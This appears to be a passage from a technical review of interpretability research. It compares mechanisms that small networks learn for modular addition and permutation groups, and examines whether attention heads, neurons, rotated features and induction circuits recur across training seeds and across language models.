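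McCracken and colleagues also ask how many frequencies a network needs. They prove that if it has $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.5. A modulus of 590 requires seven, and 5,900 requires nine. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs grew the same way when the team varied the modulus. But the theorem uses the Clock's scores. A Pizza multiplies each score by a factor that may be small, so the same frequencies can leave it with a much smaller lead on some inputs.

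For a broader test, the team trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers with many training settings. They fitted waves to the neurons and replaced the real activations with the fitted values. The networks still gave the right answers over a large range of settings. Simple neurons fitted the first layer well in every architecture, but later layers of the transformers also required waves in $a + b$, so simple neurons alone do not fully describe them. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as we would expect from the comparison with the theorem.

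The number of frequencies a network learns varies with the training recipe. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all of the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

The shared description is specific enough to exclude some possibilities. Only 55 of the 462 ways to choose five numbers from eleven are runs of evenly spaced neighbours, and a network that had memorised its answers would not be expected to favour them. But most of what the description excludes follows from the assumption that neurons respond in waves, since a theorem in the same paper shows that, under this assumption, first-layer neurons activate on approximate cosets. The evidence for the schema is therefore mainly the evidence that waves fit the neurons' responses.

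### A closer look at Clock networks

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested the unification in more detail. Their team overlaps heavily with the one that proposed it, so this is not an independent check. They took all the first-layer neurons of one frequency and examined the shape that their combined pre-ReLU activations form over all input pairs.

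The two main possible shapes for a group of simple neurons are a disc and a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If each neuron's preferences for $a$ and $b$ are aligned, the group carries only the sum of the two points on the circle, which takes two numbers and fills a disc. If the preferences vary independently, the group carries both points separately, which takes four numbers and gives a torus. A Clock whose attention layer had already added the angles would show a thin circle at this stage, but a theorem in the paper rules this out for simple neurons that treat the inputs alike.

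Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the test to a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both gave a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variation. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side gave a torus, so the method can detect a difference. Several hundred further networks showed the same pattern. The team concludes that the textbook Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

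These results are good evidence that the two kinds of network start in the same way, but weaker evidence about what happens next. In Yip and colleagues' version of the Clock, the multiplication happens in the MLP, after attention, so the absence of a circle before the MLP does not refute that version.

The paper's appendix compares the two architectures' distributions of the original gradient symmetricity, measured over all inputs, using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.78, which the appendix calls a very strong difference, but it was only 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Neither measure separates every Clock from every Pizza, and networks with standard attention cover a wide range between the extremes. The two architectures still tend to differ in how they use their inputs, but probably by degree, so a single label for each exaggerates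 the contrast.

The paper's broadest claim is that all these networks break down one map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, into different stages. This is less informative than it may seem, because any network that places numbers on circles and adds them correctly has to get from pairs of points to a single point somehow. The claim that the first layer is a disc is more informative, because the MLP with separate embeddings shows that it could have been false.

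### From addition to permutations

Addition modulo $p$ is a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, along with a neutral element and a way to undo each element. The permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects form another group, called $S_5$. It has 120 elements, and combining two of them means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. The order usually matters, unlike in addition.

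Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for every finite group, based on representation theory, which studies how matrices can stand in for group elements. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network is supposed to work in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in the embeddings.
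2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The trace is highest when $c = ab$.

For addition modulo $p$, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. The Clock is thus a special case in which each frequency specifies a representation.

A group has a limited number of basic, or irreducible, representations. For $S_5$, one of them, the sign representation, maps a permutation to 1 if an even number of swaps would produce it and to −1 if an odd number would. Another, the standard representation, maps each permutation to a 4 × 4 matrix. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, these two representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logits. Removing the parts of the hidden activations that matched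 $\rho(ab)$ in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched only $\rho(a)$ or $\rho(b)$ had no effect on the loss, as expected if the network uses the proposed algorithm.

The team then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and reported that all the networks used this algorithm. They differed in which representations they learned. In 50 runs on $S_5$ that differed only in their seed, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned more, and some used other representations of four or five dimensions. Transformers learned fewer than MLPs despite having more parameters. The team had expected networks to learn the simplest representations available, but the networks often did not. The team took these results as support for weak universality and as evidence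 against the strong form.

### The dispute over cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on permutations with the same architecture but explained the network differently. In their account, each neuron helps to test one yes-or-no fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves object 1 to place 5, and no neuron multiplies matrices except in the trivial case of the sign.

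A network needs only two pieces of information to check this fact: the place $k$ to which the first rearrangement moves object 1, and the place $k'$ from which the second moves an object to place 5. The combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when $k = k'$. A neuron can compare the two places by giving the five possible values of $k$ the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, giving the values of $k'$ the same numbers with their signs reversed, and adding the two numbers. The sum is zero when the places match. When it is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out a match. When it is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, just as it does for a match, so a partner neuron with opposite signs has to detect the mismatch.

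The permutations that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset, in a more general sense than the one used for remainders. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. They checked whether each neuron's input was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one). More than 99 per cent of neurons fitted some subgroup at least loosely, and most of those fitted almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged.

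They also tested the account by changing the networks in ways that it said should or should not matter.

| Change | Prediction of the coset account | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two embeddings | Failure, because the two inputs use different cosets | 1% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | No effect, because matches still add up to zero | 100% |
| Reverse the signs of one input | Failure, because matches no longer cancel | 0% |
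| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | Little harm or an improvement, because no mismatch stays hidden | 100%, with a much lower loss |

Substituting the absolute value is the most informative of these changes. Using a function that the network was not trained with would normally harm performance, and Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement.

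Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Suppose a combined permutation puts five objects in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, and a candidate answer puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The two orders agree in three places, so a network that scores candidates by counting agreements gives this candidate 3 and the right answer 5. The trace in the standard representation is always one less than that count, so it gives 2 and 4. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore also produce logits that follow the trace.

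The two accounts are even closer in the middle of the computation. For five objects, there are 25 yes-or-no questions of the form "does the permutation move object $i$ to place $j$?" Arranged in a square, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers form the matrix that represents the permutation. The standard representation is a part of that matrix in different coordinates, so finding $\rho(ab)$ in the activations gives a researcher the same information as finding the 25 answers. The accounts differ in how the network computes this information. In the matrix account, it multiplies entries and adds up the products, while in the coset account, each neuron subtracts one number from another and rectifies the result. The interventions support the subtraction account, at least for permutations.

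The choice of description also affects what seems to recur between training runs. Stander and colleagues found neurons built on the symmetries of a pentagon that behaved identically across runs but matched one representation in some runs and a different one in others. These neurons count as two features when described by representation but as one when described by subgroup. Some of the variation between seeds in the earlier study might therefore come from how the features were described. Not all of it can, because the networks trained on permutations also differed in which subgroups they used.

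McCracken and colleagues treat this result as the other half of their unification. Since networks seem to use cosets for permutations and approximate cosets for addition, they conjecture that networks may use one or the other for every group, though they had not tested the groups in between. The representation account has the advantage of already covering both cases with one formula, but its second step seems to be wrong about permutations.

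### Unification and proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a circuit built on a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute among themselves. The standard representation of $S_5$ has a ρ-set of five vectors, one for each of the five objects being permuted, and every permutation rearranges the vectors as it rearranges the objects. The permutations that send one chosen vector to another form a coset, so a ρ-set relates the representation's matrices, which move the vectors, to cosets, which describe where the vectors go.

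The team checked its explanation with compact proofs. The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy on $S_5$ is to run all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to reach a guarantee with less computation, for example by showing that many inputs must behave alike. If the explanation leaves out something the network depends on, the proof has to allow for the worst case and the guarantee becomes weak. Compact proofs therefore penalize vague explanations, as a test for schemas should. A statement such as "the network combines group elements correctly" saves no computation because it gives no reason to skip any input.

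A proof of this kind starts from the weights of one network, so to support a claim about training runs, researchers have to repeat it for many seeds and report how often it gives a useful guarantee. Because the guarantee concerns accuracy, a successful proof doesn't rule out other explanations that would also have worked.

### Predictions that would settle the matter

Under the relevance standard, whether Clock and Pizza networks share a mechanism depends on what someone wants explained. In both kinds of network, several frequencies each score the possible answers, and their scores all peak at the right one. This schema is enough to explain why a network answers 2 rather than 3 when given 4 and 9. It doesn't explain why a Pizza network is more confident about 1 + 1 than about 4 + 9, because a pure Clock network also fits the schema but is equally confident about both.

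An interchange intervention would distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. In a network with frequencies 1 and 3, one could run the inputs 1 and 1, then copy the part of the last hidden layer that carries frequency 3 into a run on 4 and 9, which has the same sum modulo 11. If the network is a pure Clock, nothing should change, because that part of the layer represents only the sum. If it is a Pizza, the score of the right answer should rise from 0.56 to 1.14. The approximate Chinese Remainder account is compatible with either result. In this respect it is less specific than the two algorithms it covers, but it still makes testable predictions, such as how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus.

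The same experiment can test the shared part of the schema. If the inputs for the copied run are 1 and 2, whose sum is 3, then frequency 3 should contribute most to the score for answer 3, while frequency 1 should still contribute most to the score for answer 2. A pure Clock should give answer 3 a total score of 1.84 and answer 2 a total score of 0.86. A network that looked up whole pairs in a memorised table would not be expected to produce these scores. For a network that uses frequencies 2 and 5, the researcher would copy a different part of the layer but could calculate the expected scores in advance by the same rule.

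Tests like these need examples where the correct answer is already known. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of circuits in language models. They found that circuits with different connections often did the same job, since connections found on one kind of input also worked on the others. To check that their tests could also detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The network had to copy from the prompt when it saw one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from memory when it saw another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of these networks, and the tests detected the difference in all six. For modular addition, the MLP with separate embeddings can serve as a known example, but only for the geometry of the first layer. A comparable check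 on the later layers would need networks constructed to be pure Clocks and pure Pizzas.

For groups, the most useful evidence would come from operations that lie between addition and the permutations of five or six objects. The rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides form a group that has some exact subgroups, but its rotations can't be divided into smaller subgroups. The approximate-coset account predicts wave-like neurons for the rotations, which respond to neighbouring rotations rather than exact matches. Chughtai and colleagues included two such groups, for polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and reported that the representation account fitted them. They tested for matrices, but the dispute over permutations shows that such tests can succeed in a network that never multiplies any. A better test would be to replace the ReLU in those networks with an absolute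 value, or to reverse the sign of one input.

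## Language models retrained from different seeds

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 small networks that differed only in their seed. Language models cost far more to train, and Trott notes that most developers do not release additional training runs. Researchers who want to know whether a circuit recurs therefore train small models themselves or use one of the few open model families with several seeds, such as Pythia.

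### Attention heads across 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, covering 26 configurations. Of these, 24 came from training 12 small transformer designs with each of two weight-adjustment procedures (optimisers), Adam and AdamW. The designs had 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, and either MLP blocks or none, and each configuration had 50 refits. The other two configurations were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters, trained with each optimiser and refitted five times.

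The team compared heads by their attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table with one row per token, which lists how the head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones. The rows and columns stand for the tokens of the prompt, which are the same for every model, so there is no need to find a rotation before comparing two refits. The stability score takes four steps:

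1. Choose one refit as the anchor and pick one of its heads.
2. Run 100 prompts through the anchor and a second refit. Compare the head's pattern with that of every head in the same layer of the second refit, using cosine similarity, and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat with every other refit and average the results.

In symbols, for a head $h$ in anchor $m$ and $N$ refits,

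$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h' \text{ in refit } n} \bar{s}(h, h'),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity from step 2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns are identical and 0 when the heads never attend to the same token.

In a model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, trained with Adam, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the end. The dip was larger in deeper models. In nearly all the 8- and 12-layer architectures, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the model. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other refit raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches were still at the same depth, although those of middle-layer heads were spread over neighbouring layers.

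A score of 0.70 indicates a real but partial likeness, not that 70 per cent of the heads recur. For comparison, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly over every token it can read have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{H_n/n}$ on a prompt of $n$ tokens, where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The team asked for prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, on which this mismatched pair would score between 0.47 and 0.25, well below 0.70.

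Stability also fell sharply when the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Part of the fall could come from the same arithmetic in the measure, since our mismatched pair also scores lower on longer prompts even though neither head has changed.

The dip in the middle layers also depends on how similar the heads within a layer are. Heads in early and late layers tend to have patterns like those of their neighbours, so each has several good candidates for a match. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so each has only one. Two heads in the anchor may also have the same match, so a high score does not establish a one-to-one correspondence.

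### Weight decay and the importance of unstable heads

Layers with large query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation varied widely, from −0.03 to −0.84 among the 8-layer architectures. AdamW was a possible remedy because its weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Switching to it clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them, but raised it only a little in shallow models with MLP blocks.

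Switching optimisers made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text. Two training recipes can produce models that perform about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are across seeds, so a finding that some circuit varies between seeds may hold for only one of the recipes. The middle layers were the least stable with either optimiser.

Bali and colleagues also ablated the anchor's heads one at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with stability. The correlations were small and noisy but mostly negative, and the team concludes from the trend across layers that unstable heads matter more in later layers. This evidence is weak because each correlation uses only 8, 12 or 16 heads from a single refit, and other heads may have compensated for the missing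 one. If the conclusion is right, a researcher who kept only the reproducible heads would leave out some that the model relies on.

The residual stream was more stable across seeds than the attention heads in all the architectures. The team measured its stability with CKA, a representational similarity metric, so its scores are not on the same scale as the heads' scores. CKA also ignores rotations, so two retrained models could score highly while storing the same information along different directions.

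### What an attention pattern leaves out

An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it copies or how later layers use the copy. Suppose two heads both attend to the previous token, but one passes on the token's identity and the other passes on only whether it ended a word. Their patterns would match perfectly even though the heads do different things. The score can also miss a real match. If one head does a job in the first retrained model and two heads share that job in the second, neither of the two may closely resemble the single head, even though together they do the same work.

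*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to infer a head's function from its attention pattern. The paper examines how Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head directed 76 per cent of its attention from the noun to the word that settled the noun's meaning. The head's attention to such words grew during training as the model got better at distinguishing the senses, and ablating the candidate heads made the model worse at this task.

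They then changed the sentences, for instance by putting "kind of" between the modifier and the noun or by using a verb as the clue. The small model's heads performed poorly on these. A head that had seemed to distinguish word senses depended heavily on the clue's position and part of speech. A larger model, with 410 million parameters, had several heads that performed much better. Matching heads across seeds on the original sentences alone would not have shown whether a head followed a narrow rule or a general one.

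### When previous-token heads appear

Trott followed previous-token heads through training in 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the token before it. A perfect previous-token head scores 1. One that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens.

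Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model at 16 points in training and recorded the highest score of any head. In models of every size, this score rose sharply at around step 1,000 (a step is one update of the weights), when the models had seen about two billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation among all 36 models. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started a little earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

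The timing is less exact than these figures suggest. Curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later than the other. Pythia's early checkpoints also come at roughly doubling steps (512, 1,000, 2,000), so a shared onset means agreement to within about a factor of two. All the models learned from the same data, which may strongly influence when the onset occurs.

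Position varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest head ended up in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others, and its position varied even more between models of different sizes. When Trott used a different measure, the ratio of attention on the previous token to attention on the token itself, the results for position changed but the results for timing did not.

### Four seeds of a two-layer transformer

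Previous-token heads matter for schemas because induction heads in a later layer use their output. Previous-token heads record at each position which token came before it, and induction heads use that information to continue a repeated sequence. A comparison across seeds should check both roles together.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Embryology of a Language Model*, using a transformer with three million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. They used four training runs with different starting weights and a different order of training data. An earlier analysis had identified which heads fill each of three roles in each run. The heads in each layer are numbered from 0 to 7.

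| Seed | Previous-token heads, first layer | Current-token head, first layer | Induction heads, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

The numbers assigned to the heads are arbitrary, but the runs do differ in how many heads fill each role. A schema with exactly one head in each role would fit only seeds 2 and 3, while one that allows several heads to share a role fits all four. The two runs with a pair of previous-token heads are also the two with a pair of induction heads, but four runs are too few to tell whether that is a coincidence.

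Wang and colleagues then looked for organisation without deciding on the roles in advance. They used susceptibility, which they estimate by making many small random changes to a model's weights. A head supports a particular next token if the changes to that head that worsen the model's predictions overall also make the token less likely, and suppresses it if they make the token more likely. With 16 heads, each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers, one for each head. The team calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens and drew a map in which tokens with similar lists lie close together.

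The maps from all four seeds were long and thin, with the same kinds of tokens in the same regions. Tokens from repeated sequences lay along one side and word endings along the other, and a cluster of spaces stuck out like a fin. Wang and colleagues call this a universal "body plan", but they judged the similarity mostly by eye, and UMAP, the technique that draws the maps, can distort distances. In the seed they studied most closely, 95 per cent of the variation lay along a single axis, from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads suppress, and this alone could explain why all four maps are long and thin.

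The second axis, which runs from repeated sequences to word endings, is better evidence of a common mechanism. In every seed, the heads that stand out on it belong to the circuit for repeated sequences, although the heads themselves differ from seed to seed.

The runs also developed in much the same order. Models with this architecture first learn common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. Previous-token heads form next, followed by induction heads. The boundaries between these stages differed only slightly from seed to seed. The mechanism partly explains the order, since an induction head needs the information that a previous-token head adds at each position.

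Other parts of the history varied. In seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4, the cluster of spaces broke away from the rest of the map during training. All four runs still ended with a fin. Wang and colleagues do not know what caused the difference. They suspect that the fin reflects some way of counting spaces, but they cannot yet say how the heads do it, so their account is a mechanism sketch.

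### Neurons that recur

Single neurons recur much less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. It correlates the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some switched attention heads off, some made the model's prediction more or less certain, and others raised or lowered the probability of a set of next tokens.

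*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) traces universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and grew in number, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. This shows that universal neurons matter to the models, but not that two matched neurons do the same job, because each could matter for a different reason.

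Two models can represent much of the same information even if only 5 per cent or fewer of their neurons match. Suppose that one network has one neuron for feature X and a second neuron for feature Y, and that X and Y vary independently and by the same amount. Another network could represent both features with one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. It would have the same information, but neither of these neurons would correlate with either of the originals at more than 0.71. Finding what the networks share would require comparing directions instead of neurons.

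### One rotation per pair of models

A network's directions are less constrained in the residual stream than in a layer of neurons. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activations would generally change what the block computes. The residual stream has no such function acting on each coordinate, so apart from some complications with rescaling, we could rotate the stream, adjust every component that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs.

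*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that models trained from different seeds differ in this way. McCann, an independent researcher, trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to the activations of a model trained from another seed. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of features that are nearly all zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. The autoencoder usually failed on the second model. McCann then rotated the second model's activations to fit the first's and tried again.

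He found the rotation by orthogonal Procrustes analysis. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be tables of the two models' activations on the same text, with one row per token and the column averages subtracted. The method looks for

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert_F,$$

the rotation (or reflection) that makes the sum of squared differences as small as possible. The solution needs no training. One factorises the matrix $A_2^\top A_1$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, a standard operation called singular value decomposition, and sets $R = UV^\top$.

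Suppose that three tokens have the two-dimensional activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) in the first model, and (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 2) in the second. The second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees. A feature defined as the first coordinate has the values 2, 0 and 2 in the first model but 0, −1 and −1 in the second. If we rotate the second set back, the values are 2, 0 and 2 again.

McCann tested the idea on a two-layer transformer that tracks matching brackets and has about 104,000 parameters, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, which has 71 million parameters. In the main bracket experiments, five seeds shared their input and output weights. The table gives the results across several points in each model. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always outputs the average activation.

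| | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance on another seed, no rotation | Below 0 inside the network | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

A further five bracket models, which shared no weights, gave similar reconstructions, with explained variance of about 0.97 to 0.99 after rotation.

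The large improvement in reconstruction mostly indicates that the rotation has lined up the overall spread of the two sets of activations. McCann also fed the bracket model's autoencoder random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations, and the autoencoder still reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98.

The correlations of feature activity are a better test because they measure whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. They rose substantially after rotation but stayed well below 1. In Pythia-70m, about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5 at best, and about 15 per cent at worst. McCann accepts that a smaller difference remains that no rotation removes.

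He had also set thresholds in advance for deciding whether seeds shared a mechanism. For the bracket models, he aligned the seeds' weights, then used the effects of ablating ten components in one seed to predict the effects of ablating the corresponding components in the others. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.52 to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99. The seeds computed nearly the same function but depended on their components to different degrees.

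Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann found that vectors from one Pythia seed did not transfer properly to another when he applied them without rotation. In his post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he predicts that rotating them would improve the transfer.

### Is the rotation random?

McCann makes the stronger claim that the rotation between two seeds looks uniformly random. He gives two main reasons. In 512 dimensions, the distance between a random rotation and no rotation should be about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$, and the measured average was 31.99. The rotations' eigenvalues, which describe how far a rotation turns the activations in different planes, were also spread as evenly as a random rotation's would be.

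An operation that only renumbers the axes can pass both tests. One example moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front. Its distance from the identity (no rotation) is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced. McCann does rule out a pure renumbering, because the nearest one was still 29.6 away from the measured rotation. But his two main tests cannot establish randomness, and a rotation that partly preserves some of the axes could also pass them. Both tests also give directions in which the activations barely vary as much weight as any others, although these directions have little influence on the fit. Noise in them could therefore make a partly ordered rotation look random.

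Another of his findings is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When he trained separate autoencoders on different Pythia seeds, their decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If one seed's features were a random rotation of another's, a direction's best match among about 4,000 others in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The close match may be because the autoencoders started from the same random values and their decoders moved little during training. Training each autoencoder from a different start would test this.

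*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seed, at five sizes and many points in training. It measures how much better the models' original axes match than randomly rotated ones. The paper's title describes the axes as partially canonical, meaning that independently trained models agree on them to some extent. If so, the rotation between seeds is not uniformly random.

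No other team appears to have repeated McCann's analysis. He says his claim about randomness needs the most scrutiny, and he has not tested models with ten billion parameters or more. Related work lends some support to the weaker claim that a rotation captures much of what two networks share. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 study of image networks trained from different starting weights, in which Procrustes rotations aligned the later layers as accurately as unrestricted linear maps.

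*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained on different languages, which is a larger change than a new seed. In one layer, the error left after rotating one model's activations to match another's was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target activations. Most of this error lay in directions where the target model's activations vary little, and more flexible maps did no better at retrieval. A rotation can therefore leave a large numerical error that has little effect on how useful the alignment is.

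A stronger test of a shared mechanism would combine rotation with patching. A researcher could take an activation from the model trained from one seed, rotate it, copy it into the model trained from the other seed, and check whether the output changes as a causal model predicts.

### From single neurons to the order of learning

The studies used different measures on different models, so we can only roughly rank how well each part of a model recurs. Individual neurons recur least, at 1 to 5 per cent across the GPT-2 seeds. The attention patterns of individual heads recur more. They can recur almost perfectly in the first layer but only partly in the middle layers, and how much they recur also depends on the optimiser. The overall arrangement of the residual stream recurs best, provided that the comparison allows for a rotation. Even then, many single features within it lack a close counterpart.

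All four seeds of the two-layer transformer had previous-token heads and induction heads in the same layers, although the number of such heads varied. A mechanism schema applies at the level of these roles, but the evidence comes from one very small architecture and a behaviour that is unusually simple to describe.

The order and timing of development were the most consistent across seeds, and the timing result has the broadest support, from 36 models of four sizes. But these results are the least informative about mechanism, because two networks could acquire an ability at the same step and carry it out differently. McCann compared ablations in the bracket models, which is the closest thing to a direct test of mechanism, and found only moderate agreement between seeds.

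## Comparisons between different language models

Models trained from different seeds share an architecture and a dataset, whereas models from different makers usually differ in size, data and design. If models from different makers share a mechanism, it is unlikely to be a product of one model's size, data or design, but if their mechanisms differ, it's hard to tell which of these was responsible. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in training, so a circuit found in the smallest GPT-2 may not exist in the next size up. Induction heads are the main exception to this focus on single models, and the best candidate for a schema that holds across language models.

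### Two roles in copying

Suppose a model reads the five tokens "red fox and a red". A circuit with two roles can predict "fox" as the next token:

1. At position 2, a previous-token head reads position 1 and records that "red" came just before.
2. At position 5, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that has "red" recorded as its predecessor, and finds position 2.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2, which raises the score of "fox".

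The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues therefore tested for it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) using random tokens repeated in the same order. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's score. This definition does not specify how the head finds the token to attend to.

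"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, with one training run each. The largest series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in every ordinary model with more than one layer. They never formed in ordinary one-layer models. The schema predicts this because its second role needs information written by an earlier layer.

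Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. Each position in a transformer has a key, a list of numbers that other positions use to find it. In the altered models, each head could blend a position's key with that of the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The architecture now performs the previous-token head's function, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change became sharply better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models do not, and two-layer models with the change improved sooner than ordinary two-layer models. This is unusually good evidence for a schema because the experiment built one of the schema's roles into the architecture.

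The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in the small models and relied on correlations for the rest. Models trained on the same dataset also all saw the same examples in the same order, although small models trained only on books behaved similarly.

### A second way to find the earlier token

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 can do the same task another way, which they call pointer arithmetic. This method depends on each token's position being added to the residual stream. GPT-2 does this, but their own models did not, so those models could not use the method.

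| | Previous-token route | Pointer route |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Records at position 2 that "red" came before | Records at position 5 that "red" last occurred at position 1 |
| Later head | Searches for "preceded by red" and finds position 2 | Adds one to the recorded position and attends to position 2 |
| Prediction | "fox" | "fox" |

Both later heads pass the behavioural test, but an intervention could distinguish them. Erasing what the earlier head wrote at position 2 would stop the first route from working, but not the second. A schema that includes a previous-token head therefore does not describe the pointer route. In a coarser schema that covers both routes, an earlier head supplies information that lets a later head find what followed the last occurrence, and the later head copies it. This schema still excludes a model that has memorised which words usually follow "red".

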